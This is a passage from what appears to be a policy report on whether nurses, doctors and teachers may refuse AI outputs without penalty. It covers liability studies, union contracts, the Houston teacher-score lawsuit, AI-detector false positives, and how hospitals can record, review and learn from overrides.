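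Participants were more lenient when they knew that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong, perhaps because a bleed that such a reliable system misses must be hard to see. Another group learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that telling people the error rates clearly reduced perceived liability. Measuring how often its alerts are wrong may therefore help a hospital defend its staff as well as improve the system.

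The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment with 282 mock jurors. In one version, the AI flagged a scan and the radiologist then read it once and found no bleeding. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two. A hospital that wants its staff to have this protection has to allow time for the second reading. The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleeding both times.

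The participants in these experiments read a short summary instead of hearing experts and arguing with each other, as real jurors do. The experiments also covered doctors, not nurses working under a protocol. They left out refusals that go well, since in each story the patient was harmed or the radiologist had missed something. That is what you would expect in a lawsuit, because a patient whose nurse rightly refuses a dangerous treatment has nothing to sue about. The findings are therefore a poor guide to whether refusing is wise, but they explain why a clinician thinking about a lawsuit might comply.

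### What an employer can promise

A hospital's rule against penalties is an agreement with its staff, not with the patient, so it cannot take away the patient's right to sue. A judge, jury or licensing board may also disagree with the hospital's reviewers about whether a refusal was reasonable. A rule that calls staff "fully protected" is therefore false, and a nurse who relied on it could still be sued or disciplined.

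The hospital can still take on much of the cost by promising to pay for a nurse's legal defence and any damages, and not to claim the money back from her. In many countries employers are already liable for their employees' negligence, so this may cost less than it appears. Like AB 2575, the promise should cover nurses who follow a bad output as well as those who refuse a good one. Agency nurses and self-employed doctors may not have the same cover, and the hospital should tell them so before they start work.

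An employer can also provide good records. The hospital should record what the system displayed, what the clinician knew, why she refused, and how often that type of output had been wrong. These records will rightly help a careful clinician and hurt a careless one. They may also expose the employer to legal risk. After the order against UnitedHealth, a manager who writes "overrides too often" in a performance review should expect that a patient's lawyer may read it.

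### Bad care and mixed motives

The rule can protect the act of refusing without protecting poor care. This distinction addresses a worry managers may have, that an incompetent nurse will describe every mistake as an override and become impossible to dismiss. If a nurse declines ten alerts without going to the bedside, her hospital can discipline her for failing to assess ten patients, just as it could if she had accepted all ten without seeing the patients.

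One way to separate complaints about care from complaints about refusing is to write the complaint without mentioning the AI. "Withheld treatment without examining the patient" is about care, but the hospital should drop "Failed to follow the sepsis alert" because it faults the nurse for refusing. This helps honest managers notice when they have confused the two. But nearly everyone has some fault, so a manager who resents a nurse's refusals can still look for another one to complain about.

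The naviHealth reporting includes a case of this kind. According to Ars Technica, Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the length-of-stay target and falling behind on paperwork. Both reasons could be true. The late paperwork would probably have defeated her claim under a "solely" test like the one in AB 2575. Under a test like the U.S. Senate bill's, the company would have had to prove that it would have fired her for the paperwork alone.

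The best evidence would be how the company treated other employees whose paperwork was late. Suppose there were 40, of whom 30 had met the target and 10 had missed it. If the company dismissed three of the 30 and five of the 10, the rates of 10% and 50% would suggest that the target mattered more than the paperwork. The company might reply that the 10 were further behind on their paperwork. But a case manager who argues for longer stays has to gather evidence and talk to doctors, and she may be behind for that reason. If so, comparing her only with colleagues who were equally late would hide part of the penalty.

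A single ward rarely has enough people for such a comparison, so a hospital should instead review each case before it dismisses a nurse who has recently refused an output. Someone outside her line of management should check whether the hospital has ever dismissed anyone else for the stated fault. If the fault is clinical, reviewers can rate a mixture of her cases and her colleagues', including some in which the nurse followed the software. They will sometimes guess from the missing treatment which cases are refusals, but they can still compare how carefully each nurse examined the patient.

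In some cases it will still be unclear whether a nurse was punished for refusing or for poor care, and the rule has to specify which side loses those cases. The hospital is in a better position to bear the risk of losing, because it keeps the personnel files and can start documenting poor care well before any refusal. It will sometimes have to keep a poor nurse until it has better evidence. But if nurses lost the doubtful cases, staff would learn that managers can punish a refusal as long as they have another reason to cite.

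## Refusal in schools and universities

Teachers and lecturers also receive AI outputs that they may want to override, though their decisions are seldom as urgent as a nurse's. Software can suggest a grade, flag an essay as copied or written by AI, or give a pupil an early-warning score, which estimates the risk of failing or dropping out. But many disputes in education are about whether to use a tool at all, so being able to opt out of a tool matters as much as being able to override its output. For example, a school may tell its staff to plan lessons with a chatbot, or a university may buy one for every student.

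Refusing an AI recommendation is easier to justify in a school than in a hospital, because a teacher who plans her own lessons doesn't leave a patient unmonitored. But her reasons can be harder to check. Her colleagues may never agree on whether a class of 14-year-olds will learn more by writing a first draft without help, whereas hospital staff can see whether a patient has a dialysis catheter.

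The harm from wrongly overriding an AI recommendation depends on what the recommendation is for. A teacher who wrongly rejects a plagiarism flag lets one pupil get away with cheating, while one who wrongly rejects an early-warning score may cause a pupil to miss out on tutoring.

### What the professional bodies want

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association and union, comes closest to demanding a right to opt out. For *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), an AAUP committee invited 5,000 randomly chosen members to take a survey, and about 500 replied. Only 15% said they had to use AI. But nearly 81% had to use systems such as the teaching platform Canvas, which include predictive analytics, so some may be using AI without realising it. At least 95% thought it important to have meaningful opt-out policies.

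People who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply, and the committee says the results may not represent all members. Some figures are also confusing. In one place, 76% of respondents say AI has at least somewhat reduced their enthusiasm for their jobs, and in another the figure is 38%.

The committee recommends that staff and students be able to opt out of technology in ways that "will not impose a burden on them" or worsen their working or learning conditions. This goes beyond a ban on punishment, because a lecturer who could avoid an AI marking tool only by marking all weekend would not have a real choice under this standard. The recommendation binds a university only if the university adopts the wording in a contract or handbook.

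*Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, a companion guide by Kresge, Rader and colleagues (2026), proposes an elected board with "veto power" over educational technology. The committee's report asks only for the ability to "meaningfully challenge" decisions about such technology, which would still let a university buy software over objections.

The National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, has a policy that gives teachers more support for overriding AI recommendations than for declining to use AI tools. Nearly 7,000 delegates approved it in July 2024 (NEA, 2024). The policy, printed in the NEA's *VII. Full Statement Text*, calls for schools to base "high-stakes or determinative decisions", including those on assessing, placing and disciplining students, mainly on human judgment and never on AI analysis alone. It does not give individual teachers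 a right to decline a tool. In July 2025 the union voted to draft model contract language on AI, but Education Week (2025) does not list a right to decline among the topics.

Sparks (2026) reports in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies in the summer of 2025. By May 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for schools to roll back much of their pupils' use of digital technology. This would spare some teachers from having to refuse, but it would also overrule colleagues who find the tools useful.

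The oldest international statement, a 1966 recommendation by UNESCO (the United Nations education agency) and the International Labour Organization, is still one of the most useful. It gives teachers an essential role in choosing and adapting teaching material within approved programmes. The recommendation is not binding, and the reference to approved programmes leaves the authorities in charge of the curriculum. UNESCO's 2024 *AI competency framework for teachers* treats human agency and accountability as things for teachers to learn rather than as rights.

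Britain's Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, does not allow AI to be the sole marker of work that counts towards a qualification. A person must read the whole piece and decide the mark, whatever the software suggests. This makes independent judgment part of the job, so a teacher who rejects a suggested mark is following the rules.

### Refusing on principle

Some educators want to refuse generative AI altogether. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), whose first two signatories are Melanie Dusseau and Miriam Reynoldson, has 1,467 signatures, 1,302 of them verified. The signatories pledge not to use generative AI to mark work, give feedback or design courses, and not to rewrite the curriculum to teach "AI literacy". They ask institutions to honour their right to keep these commitments.

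They object on moral grounds to exploitative labour, the use of artists' work without permission and environmental harm. On educational grounds, they say there is too little evidence that students learn more with these tools. A school can respond to a moral objection by giving the task to someone else, as a hospital can for a conscientious objector. It should treat an educational objection as a possible reason to change the lesson for everyone.

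Critics have called letters like this a backward attempt to restrain or ban AI. Furze (2025) replies in *The Right to Resist* that the letter does not call for a ban, and he is right about the text, which commits only the people who sign it. Another objection is that students will need to understand AI whatever their teachers think of it. The NEA says AI literacy "must be part of every student's basic education" and worries that poorer pupils will fall behind without access to the tools. Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* (2026), a report on a survey of American college faculty, similarly says the challenge is to shape how higher education uses generative AI, since the technology will have an influence anyway.

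The objection is much stronger against some pledges than others. A teacher who marks essays herself may return them later, but her pupils lose little else. If she refuses to teach a unit on AI that the curriculum requires, her pupils miss material that other classes get. The school could let a colleague teach the unit, but it shouldn't let the teacher drop it. Her objection also shouldn't stop a disabled pupil from using speech recognition or another AI tool that he needs to follow the lesson.

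### Where academic freedom stops

Academic freedom protects university staff from interference in their research and teaching. When one lecturer is responsible for a course, it normally covers her choice of material, methods and assignments. A historian can tell her seminar to write essays by hand, or decline to make her slides with a chatbot. The AAUP's report applies this principle to AI, calling it "the prerogative of educators" to choose the best teaching method and to decide whether AI is appropriate.

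A lecturer has less freedom to refuse when she shares a syllabus. *The Freedom to Teach*, a 2013 AAUP statement, accepts that instructors who teach sections of the same course may choose its texts together, and that their decision outweighs one member's preference. If 12 lecturers agree on an AI exercise for first-year writing, one of them may argue against it but can't drop it alone. The statement also says that administrators should not impose a common syllabus unilaterally, so if the exercise came from the dean, the lecturer would have a much stronger case for refusing it.

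Academic freedom gives individuals even less control over systems that a whole institution uses. In 2025 California State University bought 18 months of access to a version of ChatGPT for students on all its campuses, for nearly $17 million. Kresge and colleagues reprint a resolution in which the faculty senate at its Northridge campus called on the university to withdraw from the deal. The senate complained that the purchase had disrupted teaching for lecturers worried about misuse and for those who had built courses around rival AI products. Lecturers could leave ChatGPT out of their assignments, but they could not stop their students from having it, and the senate could not force the university to withdraw.

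American courts disagree about whether professors have a constitutional right over the grades they assign. In *Parate v. Isibor* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a public university may change a professor's grade but may not force him to change it. Another appeals court ruled in *Brown v. Armenti* (2001) that a professor had no constitutional right to assign grades against his university's wishes. A university could avoid this dispute by adopting the *Parate* rule as policy. A dean who preferred the grade suggested by software would then have to read the work and change the grade under her own name.

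### Schoolteachers and staff on short contracts

Schoolteachers have much less freedom of this kind. Public authorities usually set the curriculum, and in *Mayer v. Monroe County* (2007) a federal appeals court held that American schoolteachers have no constitutional right to depart from it. If a school board adopts an AI reading programme, a teacher who thinks it is useless generally has to use it while she complains.

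California's Education Code makes a teacher's grade final unless there is a clerical or mechanical mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetence. A Californian teacher therefore has more protection than many professors when she rejects a grade suggested by software, even if she has no say over whether the school buys the software.

Staff on short contracts are the easiest to punish, because an employer often needs no reason to let a contract run out. A part-time lecturer who declines her department's AI marking tool in the autumn may hear nothing about the spring term, and she has no dismissal to contest. A refusal rule should therefore count non-renewal as a penalty. If an employer doesn't renew the contract of someone who has declined a tool or output in the past year, it should give its reasons in writing and have someone outside the department check them, as a hospital should before dismissing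 a nurse who has refused an alert.

### The Houston scores

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district began judging teachers partly by an algorithm. The software, EVAAS, owned by SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the Texas average. From 2012 to 2014, student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

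The software divided each score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and sorted the results into five bands. Results below −2 fell into the lowest band. The teachers' expert pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 were in different bands even though there was no meaningful difference between them. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English were also at risk of lower scores.

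The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued the district. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check the scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, could not reproduce them. The district had also told teachers that to correct one score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

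The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) allowed one claim to proceed: that teachers could lose their jobs without a fair chance to show that a score was wrong. The judge compared the teachers to air traffic controllers who were dismissed over drug tests after the samples were destroyed. He rejected the claim that the system was too vague, because the district had told teachers they could lose their jobs over a low score. The claims that the scores were irrational and breached equal protection also failed, largely because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A public employer may therefore use a poor algorithm, as long as staff can challenge the result before they lose their jobs over it.

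The district settled later that year. According to the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them.

The ruling was narrower than people sometimes claim. The judge did not find that the scores were wrong, and he left the trade secrets protected. His reasoning applies only to public employees with a legally protected interest in their jobs. Houston teachers on fixed-term contracts had that interest only until their terms ended. The case also concerned scores about teachers, so it did not give them a right to reject an algorithm's conclusions about their pupils.

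The allegation that bears directly on refusal is that the district made supervisors align their ratings of classroom teaching with the algorithm's scores. The district denied having such a policy. The judge found the evidence disputed but held that the practice would not breach equal protection even if it existed. The district also evaluated principals on whether the district was removing enough ineffective teachers. Principals therefore had a reason to defer to a bad score even after watching an excellent lesson, much as naviHealth's care coordinators had a reason to defer to a predicted discharge date. A school that uses algorithms in appraisals should protect the appraiser as well as the teacher.

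### What contracts allow

The clearest opt-out clause in the guide by Kresge and colleagues comes from professional baseball. Players may refuse to wear devices that track their bodies, with "no consequences to a Player if he declines". No educators' contract described below includes both the right to refuse and protection from penalty in one sentence.

A 2025–29 contract for librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan comes closest to refusal authority. The AFT's *AI Toolkit* (2026) shows that the contract leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work to employees' "independent professional judgement, expertise, or discretion". A librarian could use this clause to decline a cataloguing tool or to reject some of its suggestions. The quoted clause does not mention penalties. She could argue that disciplining her for using her discretion would breach it, but a manager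 might reply that refusing a good tool is not "appropriate".

The Seattle Education Association's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (2026) would give school staff a more specific right to refuse to use AI to teach a whole class or a small group. This is a bargaining proposal, so a final contract may differ. The wording would still let the district require AI for marking, lesson planning or tutoring one pupil. Its definition of AI is also so broad that it would probably include live captions, so a teacher might claim a right to switch them off in a class with a deaf pupil. An exception for tools that a pupil needs would solve this.

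Other agreements protect staff from AI or give their union a say, without letting individuals decline it. The 2025 contract in St. Paul, Minnesota, says the district may not discipline educators or rate them poorly "solely on the basis of AI-generated data", according to the NEA's *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*. This protection has the same weakness as California's vetoed AB 2575, because a district can nearly always find another reason to discipline someone or rate them poorly. According to the AFT's *Bargaining for the future*, the St. Paul union's president first saw the need for contract language on AI when the human resources director could not promise that AI would not eliminate jobs.

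The contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane requires both sides to discuss AI. Staff there left new AI features in their teaching platform switched off because nobody had discussed them. By contrast, a memorandum from Harvard University (2026) lets a union raise concerns and bargain over some effects, "without restricting the University's use of AI in any way".

| Document | May staff decline a tool? | May they reject an output? | Protection from penalty |
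|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan librarians' contract | Yes, using their own judgment | Implied | Not stated in the AI clause |
| Seattle Education Association proposal | Yes, when teaching a class or group | Not mentioned | No use of AI in appraisal or discipline |
| St. Paul contract | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No penalty based solely on AI data |
| Spokane contract | Only collectively, until the two sides discuss it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
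| AFT draft clause for universities, reprinted by Kresge and colleagues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No discipline or formal evaluation based on generative AI |
| Harvard University memorandum | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Hollywood screenwriters' contract bars companies from making writers use generative AI to produce scripts, but allows them to require AI for tasks such as checking for copyright infringement. Schools could make a similar distinction by letting teachers decline AI for teaching, feedback and marking, while requiring everyone to use the same attendance software.

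### A flag against a pupil

Suppose a 15-year-old who moved from Brazil two years ago hands in a history essay, and an AI detector gives it a score of 87%. The school treats any essay scoring above 80% as suspected cheating and refers it to the deputy head. His teacher opens the document's editing history, which shows him writing and revising over three evenings. She compares the essay with work he did in class and asks him to explain his argument, which he does easily. She rejects the flag and marks the essay.

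The chance that a flagged pupil cheated depends partly on how often the detector flags honest essays, so a score of 87% does not mean an 87% chance of cheating. Suppose pupils hand in 200 essays, 20 of them written by AI, and the detector catches 16 of those. If it also flags 2% of the honest essays, about four of its 20 flags are wrong. If it flags 10% of the honest essays, 18 of its 34 flags are wrong, which is more than half.

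The error rate may also be higher for this pupil than for his classmates. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people writing in a second language (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of the essays to AI. Newer detectors may do better, but a school should test its own detector on work by pupils like him before relying on it.

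If a false accusation does four times as much harm as missing one case of cheating, the teacher should reject the flag when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 20%. With a 2% false-flag rate, that chance starts at 20%, and the editing history raises it well above that.

The model clause for hospitals would mostly work here. The teacher has assessed the pupil's work, has a reason that a colleague can check, and reasonably thinks an accusation would harm the pupil. There is no emergency, so the school can leave the pupil's record clean and let the mark stand while the deputy head reviews the case. If the deputy head disagrees, he should look at the editing history, speak to the pupil and make any accusation himself, rather than require the teacher to sign a report she doesn't believe.

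The clause needs one change because it considers only the person the output is about. Cheating is also unfair to the other pupils, especially if the school ranks them or the essay counts towards a qualification, so a school should tell teachers to consider fairness to the class as well as harm to the accused.

If it turns out that the boy copied the essay by hand from a chatbot over those three evenings, the teacher should still be protected, because she made sensible checks and they suggested he had written it himself. She should not be protected if she dismissed the flag because he is polite and works hard, since a less charming pupil with the same score might then be accused. She should make the same checks for every pupil the detector flags, and also before she accuses a pupil whose essay it passed.

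## Recording refusals and learning from them

A hospital that protects a nurse when she declines a false alarm also has to record the refusal, work out what caused it, fix the cause and tell her what changed. Otherwise, the same alarm can go off for the next patient. In *Your AI did not remove human judgment. It just relocated it*, Joseph complains that health systems tend to record the override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, and go no further. He calls that rate "an attendance record". Joseph works for a consultancy that advises hospitals on technology, so he has a commercial interest, but simple arithmetic supports his complaint.

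### What an override rate shows

Suppose a sepsis tool flags 200 patients in a month, of whom 40 have sepsis. Nurses override 120 of the flags.

| | Patient has sepsis | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse overrides the flag | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Nurse acts on the flag | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Of the nurses' 120 overrides, 110 (92%) were right. But the nurses also overrode the flags of 10 of the 40 patients with sepsis, a worrying 25%. A manager who saw only the 60% override rate could learn neither fact and might take the rate for defiance.

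Even the 92% is less impressive than it looks, because 80% of the flags were false alarms and a nurse who overrode flags at random would be right that often. But if she overrode as many flags as these nurses did, she would miss 24 of the 40 sepsis cases. They missed 10, so they could clearly tell many of the patients with sepsis from those without it.

Compared with acting on every flag, the nurses' decisions spared 110 patients an unnecessary response and delayed the response for 10 who needed it. Those decisions did more good than harm only if missing a case is less than 11 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm. In the earlier examples, it was four times as harmful for antibiotics and 19 times as harmful for the blood test, so the nurses may have been right to withhold antibiotics but wrong to skip the test. The hospital therefore needs to record the two decisions separately.

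Suppose the manager caps overrides at 10%, or 20 flags. Even if the nurses choose those 20 perfectly, they will have to act on at least 140 of the 160 false alarms, up from 50. With the cap, they might catch all ten missed cases. But the hospital could catch some of them, while acting on far fewer false alarms, by finding out what the ten patients had in common and telling the nurses.

An override rate near zero is also a warning. With this tool, a rate of 2% would mean that staff had acted on at least 156 false alarms. They might be afraid to refuse, too busy to check, or unable to find the override button. Such a low rate would be reassuring only if the hospital had other evidence that the tool was nearly always right.

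Staff may also simply believe the tool. Joseph describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers assessed 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A low override rate among these radiologists would have indicated automation bias. A hospital could learn more from running a similar test in training than from its override rate, and using invented patients would put nobody at risk.

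### What reviewers found when they checked

Most research on overrides concerns drug alerts, which warn prescribers about problems such as allergies or dangerous combinations of medicines. Many of these alerts follow simple rules without machine learning, so their override rates may not carry over to newer systems, but they do show that high override rates are normal.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but an earlier review,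 *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread. In its 23 studies of many kinds of alert, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure was 63.4% for allergy alerts and zero for alerts about drug combinations.

Reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so careless judging probably does not explain the differences between the studies' results. The studies covered different alerts and hospitals, and applied different criteria. A hospital therefore cannot use a figure from elsewhere to decide whether its own staff override alerts too often.

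It also cannot assume that the people who override most are the ones making mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and checked eight random overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of these appropriate. The inappropriate ones were often serious, with risks including heart damage and a sharp fall in blood pressure. A manager who disciplined all 62 for their override rates would have punished mostly sound decisions.

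Researchers, too, often report only the override rate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They recommend watching for a lasting fall in the share of alerts that staff handle appropriately. In the invented example, the nurses handled 140 of the 200 flags correctly, or 70%. Suppose that six months later they still override 120 of 200 flags, but 25 of the patients whose flags they override have sepsis. The override rate is still 60%, but the share of flags they handle correctly has dropped to 55%.

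A fall like that may be a sign of alert fatigue, in which staff stop engaging with alerts because so many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss valid alerts too. If so, reducing false alarms would do more good than tightening the rules on overriding.

### From a refusal to a repair

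The hospital first needs a usable record of refusals. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they wrote, they followed the advice in most of these "overrides". A log should therefore show whether the clinician followed all, part or none of a recommendation, and what she did instead.

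O'Sullivan and colleagues found that stock reasons such as "Will monitor" reveal little about why staff override. The one-sentence reason in the clinician's own words is more useful, if somebody reads it. But Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that tracking overrides and demanding explanations can make clinicians anxious about surveillance and push them to follow the tool to protect themselves. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for the same short reason after a random sample of acceptances. The hospital would also learn whether clinicians had looked at the patient before they agreed.

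Nobody has time to review every case, and small samples can mislead. If a reviewer picked 12 of the 120 overrides at random, she would have about a one in three chance of seeing none of the ten missed sepsis cases. The hospital should add to the review every flagged patient who later turned out to have sepsis, but keep the random sample separate to estimate how often nurses are right. It should also sample the flags that nurses acted on, since 50 of those were false alarms, and look for sepsis patients whom the tool never flagged.

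*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, offers a workable method for reviewing overrides. The researchers sampled 300 overrides, 200 of them from the 25 prescribers who overrode most. A researcher and a senior physician each reviewed the cases, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The reviewers knew that some cases came from frequent overriders but did not know any prescriber's override rate, which made it harder to assume that a prescriber was careless.

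As in a disciplinary case, reviewers should judge the refusal before they learn how the patient did. They should then read the rest of the record to find out whether the tool was right, and note both findings. If everyone on the ward already knows that the patient died, clinicians from another ward should make the first judgment.

The next job is to find the cause, which may lie in the tool, its data, the workflow or the user.

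| Where the fault lies | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The algorithm mistakes leukaemia for sepsis | Change the model, or stop its alerts for these patients |
| Data | A faulty query replaces recorded values with zeros | Correct the query and recalculate the scores |
| Workflow | An alert about a patient's medicines goes off because the doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished | Change when the alert appears |
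| User | A nurse thinks a normal temperature rules out sepsis | Train her, and check whether her colleagues think so too |

The workflow example comes from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. The researchers classed the problem as a design fault, even though the doctor had opened the list too early. Another alert in the same study went off by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Reviewers should rule out faults like these before blaming the user, because retraining one doctor won't stop the alert from interrupting others.

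Once it knows the cause, the hospital can repair the tool, restrict it or withdraw it. Suppose the oncology ward produced 45 of the false alarms and five of the sepsis cases. Switching off the alerts there would end those false alarms but also lose five useful warnings. It might be better to send the ward's alerts to a physician who knows the patients' blood counts. Withdrawal makes sense if the tool still does no better than the older method after repairs, which was roughly UC Davis's reason for dropping the BioButton. The hospital should take another sample after any change, since a repair may cause new errors.

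Finally, the organisation has to tell staff what it found and what it changed, or why it changed nothing. Offshore workers often failed to step in because they did not believe they could do so effectively. A nurse who has typed "leukaemia, not sepsis" 20 times and received no response will probably start choosing "will monitor" instead.

Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, already runs much of this cycle. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) explain that Duke's ordinary safety report has a flag for events that may involve AI. When an event is flagged, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They work with the two people accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The reviewer records the cause, the severity and the potential harm, even if none occurred,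 and the tool's owners fix the problem. Dashboards show leaders how often problems recur with each tool and at each location. Economou works in the Duke programme that oversees this process, so this is partly an insider's account.

A nurse who correctly ignores a false alarm may not think of it as a safety event, so safety reports alone would miss most of the 110 false alarms in the example. Duke also keeps a separate register of problems that are not safety events, such as poor usability. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for odd outputs. A hospital could automatically add refusals to a register like Duke's, so nurses would not have to report anything twice.

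### Who may see the names

Learning from refusals requires someone to read individual records, which carry names. The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would require each employer's policy to prohibit sharing override data on a specific professional, or on a group if someone could reasonably infer who was in it. The prohibition would cover a list of the nurses who follow the software most closely as well as a list of those who override it most.

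The bill has two exceptions. An employer could share the data when telling a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in the patient's care. It could also share them in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any breach of the law. The bill would not stop an employer from reviewing how well the AI itself performs.

The ban is a sensible response to what managers might do with a ranking of nurses. But suppose one nurse was responsible for six of the ten missed sepsis cases. In a report without names, her ward would look the same as one where ten nurses had each missed one. Her patients are in danger, and nobody can give her the help she needs without knowing who she is.

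The bill has no exception for a safety reviewer who finds such a nurse, and it does not define "sharing". A hospital could argue that a reviewer who reads the hospital's own records is not sharing anything, but that argument would be harder to make if the reviewer gave the nurse's name to someone who could retrain her. Taken literally, the ban might even apply to a nurse who tells the next shift that she declined an alert. Congress could solve this by exempting patient care and protected safety reviews. The World Medical Association's statement avoids the problem by objecting to the use of such data to penalise clinicians.

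A hospital writing its own rule has three main ways to handle the conflict. Aggregation, or reporting only totals for a ward or tool, protects individuals best and is enough to find most faults in the software. It works poorly on a small ward at night, where a total for two nurses hides very little, and it cannot identify the nurse with six missed cases.

Peer review can identify a nurse who repeatedly makes unreasonable decisions. Clinicians who do the same job would read the cases under code numbers, and someone outside the nurses' line of management would keep the list that matches codes to names. The reviewers could ask for a name only after finding a set number of unreasonable decisions under the same code, and would then arrange training or supervision. Colleagues may recognise each other's cases, however, and may go easy on a friend or hard on a rival. A small hospital could exchange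 cases with another hospital to make this less likely.

The hospital could also keep override data out of personnel files so that old refusals don't affect promotion decisions. This is weak protection by itself, because a manager who can open the override log can find the refusals there. The hospital would also have to restrict access to the log and record who opens it.

These methods work best together. Managers would see totals, peer reviewers would see coded cases, and override data would stay out of pay and appraisal decisions. If the nurse with six missed cases did not improve, the reviewers could refer her to the hospital's normal process for unsafe practice. Some nurses will still suspect that names leak, and a union could reasonably ask to audit the access records.

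Reviewers should be slow to ask which nurse made an override, because bad luck can look like incompetence. If 24 equally careful nurses each made five of the 120 overrides, chance alone would probably leave one or two of them with at least two missed cases. Two errors justify reading more of a nurse's cases, including some where she followed the alert, but they are not enough to show that she is worse than her colleagues.

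The exception for legal proceedings means that a nurse's candid note could still be used in court. Many American states keep peer review records out of malpractice trials, but this protection generally does not cover the patient's medical record. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider safe harbours or other liability protections for organisations that share information about AI safety. Meanwhile, a hospital should tell its staff which of their written comments a court could see.

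### Who reviews, and what power they need

S. 2997's committee would give staff and their unions a voice, but it could only advise. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, focuses instead on expertise. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition brings together healthcare organisations, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance suggests drawing on executives, clinicians, and specialists in compliance, information technology, safety reporting and privacy, as well as people who reflect the needs of staff and patients. But these are suggestions, and a hospital could follow the guidance without giving a bedside nurse a seat.

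The two approaches fit together well because nurses and managers might notice that the tool fails on the oncology ward without being able to find the fault in the data, and specialists who could find it might never hear about the failure. A good review body would have nurses and doctors who use the tools, someone who can inspect the software and its data, a patient safety specialist and a patient. Frontline staff should choose their own representatives and attend during paid hours.

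The people who introduced a tool should answer the body's questions but not vote on whether it failed. Joyce and colleagues similarly recommend separate teams for deploying a tool and overseeing it, with no overlapping members if possible. A small hospital may struggle to find enough people, but the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI say oversight does not need a standalone team, so an existing safety committee could do the work if it added the missing members.

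The body needs access to the override log and to patient records, with names removed where possible. It should be able to require the person responsible for a tool to answer in writing by a fixed date. It also needs the power to restrict or suspend a tool until the hospital has dealt with a serious fault.

Hospital leaders may object that a committee should not be able to switch off equipment for which they are legally responsible. They have a point, particularly if a suspension could harm patients. The chief executive could keep the power to reverse a suspension, provided she gives the governing board written reasons. The board would then know about the dispute before anyone was hurt. The 2025 guidance already recommends regular updates to the board on how the hospital uses AI and with what results.

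Between full meetings, two or three members could review new refusals every week and call the others if several nurses reported the same problem. Under the guidance, hospitals would check tools more often if they influence clinical decisions than if they only help with paperwork.

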